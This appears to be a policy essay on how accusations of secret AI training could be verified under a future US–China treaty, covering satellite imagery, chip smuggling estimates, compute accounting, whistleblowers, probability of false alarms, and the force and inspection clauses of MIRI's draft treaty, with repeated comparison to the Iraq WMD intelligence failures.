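The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a large data centre from above. It usually has large halls with flat, pale roofs, a substation, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with round fans. Pictures taken over several months show construction well and sometimes contradict companies' announcements. They cannot show the chips, and they can miss indoor chillers, distant power plants and smaller data centres in ordinary buildings.

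An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but not its chips could still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of three. Analysts often measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Inner Mongolia, or about 560 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives 169 megawatts and only 32,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Hebei province, or about 190 per megawatt. Much of the difference comes from the type of chip, and the type at Zhangbei is itself an estimate.

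Even if the analyst also estimated the site's computing power correctly, that would show only that the site could train the model. The CIA went wrong at this step with Iraq's aluminium tubes. To judge what a data centre is for, the analyst might look at how its use varies over the day, since customer demand should rise and fall with the working day while a training run continues overnight. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could show whether a site is training a model, because a government could disguise the pattern.

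People already make accusations of this kind. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) mentions an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models in Inner Mongolia on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. Inner Mongolia has one of China's national clusters of data centres, so a picture of a large data centre there would do little to confirm the allegation. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek used chips it should not have had under American export rules, which is different from training a model that nobody should train.

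### Chips that nobody can locate

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been evading the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power for AI. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

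Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without any discount for false allegations, 300,000 reported chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, and 3 million if 10 per cent does.

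Like Epoch AI's estimate, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks was a guess about things that nobody had seen. Epoch AI is much more open about the guesswork, and publishes both its range and its reasoning. But a minister could still quote the 1.6 million figure without either.

Two earlier estimates of chip smuggling fall within Epoch AI's range, but the three estimates are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the Center. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, although two countries' customs figures can also disagree because officials classify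 goods differently.

An inspector might face a dispute like the one over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. American officials suspect that some of the other 50,000 went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

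If auditors cannot account for 50,000 chips, somebody may have smuggled them, or the auditors may not yet have visited the right warehouse. Iraq's missing bombs raised the same problem, but chips do not decay as chemical weapons can, so a missing chip is probably still working somewhere. It may well be doing something the treaty allows. Even then, a company that had bought smuggled chips would want to hide them from inspectors to protect its suppliers.

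Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret data centres. They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips do and inspectors check that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips working for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time, about 11 million chip-hours remain, too few for a forbidden run that needs 50 million. But if another 50,000 chips are missing, they could have supplied 108 million chip-hours over the same period, so inspectors could not rule out a forbidden run elsewhere in the country.

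### One defecting researcher

An AI researcher might leave the accused country and say that he worked on the secret run. Scher wants to encourage people like him with anonymous channels, payment and asylum for their families. He models the payments on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This makes sense, because insiders know things that satellite images can't show. But rewards attract liars as well as honest witnesses, and Curveball probably wanted asylum too.

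CIA analysts believed Curveball partly because his technical details were plausible. Plausibility would be even weaker evidence from an informant describing secret AI training, since any competent researcher could describe a convincing training run from published papers. Questioners should first establish that the informant worked where he says he did. They should then ask for details that an outsider could not know and someone else can check, such as the serial numbers of some chips or the names of colleagues. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a real project should have left records that the informant can point to. The questioners could also hold back most of his reward until other evidence confirmed his story.

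A large project would involve many people, so if one witness's account is true, a second witness should eventually come forward. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. As AI systems take over more of the research, there may be fewer people to defect.

### The Beijing complex

Suspicion can also start without a defector or a missing chip. China is building a military complex of about 1,500 acres south-west of Beijing, which the press calls Beijing Military City. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* gives the usual explanation, that it will replace an older command centre in the Western Hills.

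In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the complex may also hide a huge data centre. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities. Webster argues that the site is big enough, that its military purpose would explain the heavy security, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. There are signs of underground construction. He labels the article's picture of excavators at the site as made by ChatGPT.

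After what he calls a preliminary and non-specialist look, Webster admits that there is "no public evidence" of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that if China's Communist Party were committed to such a programme, it "would seek to conceal any evidence", but that is true of any secret programme. The CIA reasoned the same way about Iraq's alleged mobile germ factories.

One would also expect to find everything on Webster's list, including the tunnels and the guards, at a command centre. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. That presumption would be almost useless at this site, because China would refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military headquarters whether or not it had AI chips there.

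His main technical argument is that training works better at a single site, because sending data between distant sites causes delays. That gave companies a good reason to build enormous campuses when nobody was trying to stop them. Scher and Thiergart expect a state breaking a treaty to spread the work over many smaller sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each, and to accept the loss of efficiency.

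The suspicion that a secret data centre exists would be more useful if somebody said what evidence would count against it. At the ratios of power to computing capacity for the two Chinese data centres above, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need between about 180 and 530 megawatts. Engineers can put a data centre underground, but its power supply is harder to hide. If analysts looked for new power lines, substations or generators and found far too little capacity, they should think the data centre less likely to exist.

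### How much an alarm should change a belief

Suppose an intelligence agency's alarm catches 90 per cent of states that cheat and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that do not. Before the alarm goes off, the agency thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Among 1,000 such rivals, 20 would be cheating, and the alarm would catch 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms would be right, so a flagged rival has a 27 per cent chance of being a cheat.

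If a second alarm of equal quality is independent of the first, it raises the chance that a state is cheating from 27 per cent to about 87 per cent. Among the states flagged by the first alarm, it would flag about 16 of the 18 cheats and only two or three of the 49 honest states. If it repeats the first, perhaps because two agencies have talked to the same defector, the chance stays at 27 per cent. Often nobody will know whether the two alarms are independent. If there is an even chance that the second is a repeat, the chance of cheating is only about 40 per cent.

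The result also depends on what the agency believed to begin with:

| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two, if independent | After two, with an even chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 40% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 78% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% | 93% |

All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real error rates of an alarm for a treaty that does not exist. Even with an alarm this good, an honest state has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within ten years if the alarm gives one independent reading a year. A year without an alarm should also count as evidence of compliance. On the first line of the table, it lowers the chance of cheating from 2 to about 0.2 per cent.

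### Is China racing towards general AI?

An American official who thinks China is determined to build AGI will start lower down that table than one who thinks it has other priorities. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that China is determined. He traces the goal from a 2017 national plan to a State Council policy of August 2025 that set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson thinks the Party wants both AGI and useful applications and expects each to help the other, and he rejects the common view that it mainly wants applications.

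Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, is more cautious than his article on the Beijing complex might suggest. He finds little public evidence that the Chinese state treats an AGI breakthrough as a threat serious enough to call for extreme measures. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly unused. He also says the Party may see AGI as a danger to its control, which gives Chinese technologists a reason not to promote it. He allows that China could be secretly committed to AGI.

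Johnson has the better documents, and they show that China supports frontier research with money and institutions. But he reads a lot into some of them. He treats Xi's 2018 speech on AI as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though he concedes that Xi did not use the term. He also takes a ministry's instructions about "general large models" in manufacturing as a sign that AGI had become central to industrial policy, but factories can use a general-purpose model without anyone expecting it to match a human. Webster's evidence also has a weakness, because a country that cannot buy enough good chips may build fewer data centres however ambitious it is.

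China may also be taking a different route to AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a nationwide Chinese effort to reach it through machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings. An accuser looking only for one very large training run might miss this work, or might mistake an ordinary data centre for its main site.

Even if Johnson is right about China's ambitions, those ambitions are weak evidence that China would break a treaty. A government can want something badly and still give it up if its rivals do the same. Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons of mass destruction once sanctions ended, but he had none in 2003.

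### What a shock could do

A government's starting belief can also change when different officials take charge. Buck (2025) argues in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* that this happened after 11 September 2001. A group of Republicans had been calling for Saddam's removal since the late 1990s, but they were one faction among several when Bush took office. Although the attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, they seemed to support the group's general view that hostile states were dangerous and America should use its power, so the group became dominant.

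He thinks an AI disaster could also empower people whose plans have only a loose connection to what went wrong. If someone used AI to commit a terrible crime, the disaster might empower officials whose main worry was AI taking over. A reader's comment on *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* gives a milder example. When DeepSeek trained an excellent model with relatively little computing, many people argued that this made each chip more valuable and export controls more important. The commenter thinks the result probably helped opponents of the controls instead, because it made the existing policy look feeble.

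The author says he is not an expert and points out that covid produced no such reaction. His account also leaves out how hostile Clinton's government already was to Saddam. Still, it explains why officials may reread an old file about a rival's data centres after a shock and find it much more alarming, although nothing in the file has changed. The alarm calculation cannot explain this. Anyone judging an accusation made at such a time should ask which evidence is new.

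### Where AI differs from Iraq's weapons

Inspectors who find a hidden stock of nerve agent can destroy it. A trained model is a set of files, and Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable", so bombing the data centre that produced one would not destroy any copies stored elsewhere. An attack would therefore be most useful before the training run had finished, when the evidence was likely to be weakest.

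Training also leaves little evidence behind. Enriching uranium can contaminate the soil, and Iraq could still dig up pieces of its bombs after twelve years. When a training run ends, the same chips can go straight back to lawful work. Logs, electricity bills and people's memories remain, but a government can delete or falsify the records. This makes it easier for a state to hide a secret run, and harder for an innocent state to show there wasn't one if nobody was monitoring its chips at the time. Small experiments are even harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop.

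The most serious difference from Iraq is that a missed violation may be impossible to undo. If Iraq had kept some anthrax, a few more months of inspections would probably not have made the danger much worse. Researchers such as Scher fear that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and if they are right, a 27 per cent chance of cheating is very dangerous. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state cannot be undone either, and one based on a single alarm would be a mistake about three times in four. A large training run takes months, so an accuser who notices it early may have time to look for a second, independent source before the model is finished.

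## Who may act on the accusation: testing draft AI treaty clauses

A government that thinks there is a 27 per cent chance its rival is cheating still has to decide what to do. A treaty could settle part of that decision in advance, but no treaty limiting AI training exists and none is close to being agreed.

At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

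Bessent said the channel would let either country warn the other about serious incidents with its own models, which is different from accusing the other of cheating. Nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarizes their positions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work.

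### A draft that permits force

Draft treaty texts that deal with accusations come only from outside government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They offer it as an example for negotiators and admit that the political will for it does not exist.

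The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body would track chips and monitor data centres, but either council member could veto its decisions. Three articles cover accusations:

- **Article X** provides for challenge inspections. A member asks for one, and both council members must approve it. The suspected country then has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving it. Accuser and accused must both accept the inspectors. No country has to receive more than 20 such inspections a year.
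- **Article XI** covers disputes. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give clarification within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII.
- **Article XII** lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The target may be a country that never signed.

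The clause allows force only as a last resort, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not seek regime change or annex territory, and the council reviews every action afterwards. Many treaties don't mention force, but Scher and colleagues included it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a treaty that mentions force can also limit it.

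That argument is reasonable, but the precedents cited for it, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and of Iran in June 2025, are not reassuring. By 1998 Iraq had got rid of nearly all its forbidden weapons. Three months before the 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

### Iraq under the same rules

Suppose Iraq had signed a similar agreement on weapons of mass destruction, the United States and China had been on its council, and Washington had made its accusation in September 2002. The right-hand column is inference.

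| Stage | What the draft provides | What would probably have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Clarification within five days | Iraq denies having weapons, truthfully, and cannot prove it |
| Inspection | Both council members must agree; 20 a year at most | Both agree, as both voted for resolution 1441; inspectors see 20 sites instead of 411 |
| Evidence | "Credible evidence", with no named judge | Washington finds its own October estimate credible |
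| Earlier steps | Sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council | Washington points to twelve years of sanctions and a failed appeal |
| Force | No regime change, no permanent occupation | Air strikes on suspected sites, but no lawful invasion |
| Review | By the council | The United States votes on its own conduct |

The draft would have helped most by banning regime change. American officials could not have reconciled the invasion with that ban, and a few weeks of bombing instead would have killed far fewer people than the war did.

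The draft treaty's requirement of "credible evidence" would not have held the United States back. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms, including the speed of a chip, but not "credible evidence". Article XII gives the right to act to "a State Party", which most naturally means that each state judges for itself. The United States read resolution 1441 the same way. In October 2002 its agencies had high confidence and "multiple sensitive sources". Even if the treaty had defined "credible", a government judging its own evidence would probably have decided that it met the definition.

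The inspectors also would not have had to report first. The steps that should come before force include visa bans but not an inspection. A lawyer could argue that Article I makes members use the dispute process first, since its stated purpose is to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions. However, the commentary expresses only a hope that the deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling. Even if inspectors had visited their 20 sites and found nothing, Washington would have had the same right to strike as before.

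Even the list of earlier steps does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and an accuser could describe almost any training run that way. The draft rates an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 5,000 of these chips would reach the legal limit in just under six days, which is only slightly longer than the accused state has to clarify.

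But crossing the limit is not necessarily an emergency. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with 2025 methods. Better methods would shrink this margin, and the draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would keep the same 5,000 chips busy for about 19 months. So a small breach may not be very dangerous, even though it leaves little time to respond, and a dangerous run on the same chips would leave much more time.

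The draft does not make this distinction, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised run over the limit is an attempt at superintelligence. A similar rule for Iraq would have treated the Al Samoud 2 missile's extra 33 kilometres of range as proof of a nuclear weapons programme.

It would also have been hard to say when the action was over. Under Article XII, it ends when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target gives up its equipment, or when the attacker reports that the threat has passed. Iraq could not have handed over weapons it did not have. Certification might have worked if inspectors had returned, but they might have been kept out, as in Iran. Either council member could probably have vetoed certification, too. That would have left only the attacker's report, and after air strikes alone, the United States might never have learned that it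 was wrong about Iraq.

### The accused and the accuser both have a veto

Iraq would at least have had no seat on the council. If the accused is China or the United States, the rules work worse.

Suppose the United States accuses China of breaking the treaty. Because both council members must approve any challenge inspection or finding of a violation, China could block an inspection on its own territory and a finding against it. American officials would then have an unresolved accusation and a refusal that looked like guilt, and a treaty clause would allow them to act alone.

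After a strike, the council is supposed to decide whether it was necessary. But Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions and does not make a member stand aside from its own case. If a finding against a member counts as proactive, the United States could block one against itself too. Scher and colleagues do not spell this out, and a lawyer might dispute that reading of "proactive". On the plainest reading, though, any member can block an inquiry into its own conduct, whether it is the accused before an attack or the attacker afterward.

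Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. If missiles hit a Chinese data centre and there was no agreed finding, China would have to decide for itself whether the strike was measured, and so whether its promise applied.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They can act without a treaty or council vote as long as they believe the project is an unacceptable risk. Each country should then hold back because it expects the others to interfere.

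MAIM is about striking first, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, which rests on retaliation. In that nuclear stand-off, each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, openly describe MAIM as striking first and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

A false belief would set off the sabotage as easily as a true one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold raises the related worry that governments cannot see each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create them. That is fair, but a doctrine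 of sabotage gives officials a standing reason to act on poor intelligence.

They also want to make the stand-off calmer through talks about red lines, sabotage that escalates gradually, and verification, including inspections. These would help. But they also write that if a rival protects its AI projects against attack and shrugs off demands for openness, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Anyone who applied that reasoning to Iraq would have found it guilty. A country threatened with sabotage will protect its data centres whether or not it is doing anything wrong, and it would want to keep thieves out anyway.

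Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. That may be true, but an anonymous saboteur never has to show anyone the evidence, and nobody can hold a review, so Article XII is clearly better on this point.

Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue among other objections that it is difficult to tell who carried out an attack, and they question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that deterrence needs a stage of AI progress that outsiders can see and interrupt in time. He thinks that once AI systems are improving themselves, that stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. The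 length of this stage also matters for false alarms, because a government that expects to have only days will be tempted to act on a rumour.

### Would nuclear powers strike each other?

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end a rival's programme.

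On the other hand, they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than let a rival gain an advantage, and that a government might do so again, especially if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very fast. *Against racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, because states have a reason to start such a war if they merely believe that AI would let a rival dominate them.

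That belief may already be inflated. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. They think some of the Americans who make this claim believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

If they are right about nuclear weapons, Article XII would matter most for other countries. The most likely target is a state with a fair number of chips that, roughly like Iraq in 2003, has no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. The two council members could agree about such a state fairly easily, and a mistake would do them little harm.

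### Showing inspectors the evidence

The Iraq case suggests several possible changes to these articles. An obvious one is to make the accuser hand over its evidence before it acts. The IAEA exposed the Niger papers as forgeries within a month of getting them from Washington, but the CIA never let Blix see its finding on anthrax. Article XII requires a public statement but doesn't require it to include evidence, so Powell could have written one without mentioning a source.

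Intelligence agencies will object that evidence gives away where it came from, and under this draft they would be right. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. An American official who told it about an informant in a Chinese laboratory would be telling China. (Article X also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, which is difficult to square with that rule.)

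A small panel might avoid this problem if both governments had vetted its members in advance and it reported its conclusions but not its sources. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests such a panel for testing verification methods. A panel like this would have spotted the wrong weekday in the Niger papers, but Curveball might have fooled it unless its members could question him themselves.

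### Keeping the facts apart from the decision

In March 2003 the governments that wanted to use force also decided whether Iraq had complied. Under a better rule, inspectors would establish and publish the facts, and governments would decide only how to respond.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors in nearly half of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation for AI, partly because a neutral staff's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

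They would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. They say that under past treaties, states have not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect, so verification should not depend on a state being willing to accuse.

An automatic alarm can still be false, so it should send inspectors and nothing else.

Staffing would be difficult too, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Under MIRI's draft, the council appoints the technical body's director and can recall him, so he would depend on it. A neutral finding also does not bind anyone, just as ElBaradei's did not in March 2003.

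### Time to look, with the chips switched off

Blix asked for months more to complete inspections and got less than two weeks. A treaty could guarantee inspectors a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, during which the accuser may not attack.

The main objection is that, if the accusation is true, the secret run could finish during the inspection. So the accused country would have to stop training at the suspected site for the same 60 days, with inspectors checking that the chips stayed off. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body pause a declared run and have chips powered off when it cannot verify what they are doing, but neither rule yet covers undeclared sites.

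Such a freeze has no good parallel in Iraq, where nobody could switch off a suspected stock of anthrax. It could make waiting much safer, but it would also let a government shut down a competitor's data centre just by making an accusation. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would cost just over $3 billion. If they last four years, 60 idle days would waste about $130 million of that, not counting lost customers. The accuser could agree to pay if inspectors found nothing, which would also discourage frivolous complaints.

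A freeze works only at a known site. If the accuser thinks the chips are in the country but does not know where, training could continue during the search. But the accuser could not reliably bomb the chips either. It could attack only suspected sites, which is what the United States and Britain had in Iraq.

None of this would work if the accused could veto the inspection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention prevents such a veto by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, an inspection could be blocked only if both China and the United States objected.

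Force should have the opposite default and require approval. The veto is a serious problem here, because the council would never approve an attack on one of its own members. A government that felt desperate enough would attack anyway, and Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. But that government would be acting outside the treaty, and could not claim, as the United States and Britain did in 2003, that the other members had already given permission.

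### Smaller steps first

By March 2003 the choice had narrowed to invading or sending 250,000 troops home. Daley would rather have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, starting with measures such as extra inspections or a loss of market access. MIRI's draft and MAIM both include escalating responses of this kind.

When a treaty sets out escalating steps, the failure of one can look like a reason to take the next. Iraq had nothing left to surrender, so every step short of force seemed to fail. An innocent country accused of secret AI training would be in the same position. One remedy is to require new evidence for every step, so that continued denial is never enough to justify escalation.

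It would also help to drop the exception for time-sensitive situations, or to limit it to steps governments can reverse, such as imposing sanctions or switching off chips.

### Permissions that lapse, and reviewers from outside

Like the 1990 and 2002 authorizations to use force against Iraq, the right to act under Article XII has no end date. Yet Scher and colleagues use automatic expiry elsewhere. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten the limits on training, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

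The same rule could apply to force. A permission to strike would lapse after 30 days, and renewing it would require a fresh review of the evidence. A government about to lose its permission might rush to attack while it still could. A party training in secret might also try to wait out the 30 days, but if it stopped training to do so, the permission would have at least achieved a pause. A short permission still seems safer than one that can be invoked twelve years later.

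The case for outside review of a strike is weaker than it first appears. Lord Butler reported on the British intelligence sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq, and the Chilcot inquiry did not report until 2016. A standing panel from other countries, with a deadline of a few months and no vote for the attacker, would be faster and more independent than a council judging its own members. But it could not repair a data centre or punish a nuclear power, and it would need secrets that neither the attacker nor the accused wants to share. Still, allies remembered Iraq when Washington warned them about Ukraine. A prompt public finding that a strike had been a mistake would make it harder to convince others of the next accusation, and officials might consider that before ordering a strike.

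### How much proof is enough

All these rules depend on how much doubt a government will accept, which is a question engineers cannot answer. Daley starts from the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a scientist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

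Daley concludes that "adequate" verification is always a political judgement. Scientists can calculate how often an alarm will be wrong, but not whether a 27 per cent chance of cheating justifies an inspection, a freeze or an attack. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year is also a political judgement, as was Khrushchev's limit of three.

He also describes a cycle that can begin when a country restricts what inspectors can see because it fears spying. The restrictions leave more doubt, which politicians who dislike the treaty use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. Anyone who can imagine a way to cheat can call the whole agreement unverifiable, and officials who dismissed the inspections in Iraq had a similar advantage.

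If the standard of proof is a political choice, the parties should make it before anyone is accused. A clause that requires only "credible evidence" postpones that choice until there is an accusation, when one side is frightened and the other is offended. But Resolution 1441 won all fifteen Security Council votes by being vague, and negotiators who insist on specifying exactly how much proof justifies force may end up with no treaty.

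Daley's own proposal is more modest. He wants the two countries to start testing monitoring methods together before their positions harden, to learn what the methods detect, how quickly, and which secrets they reveal. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests. He thinks there will be less time for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin unofficially while the governments still argue.
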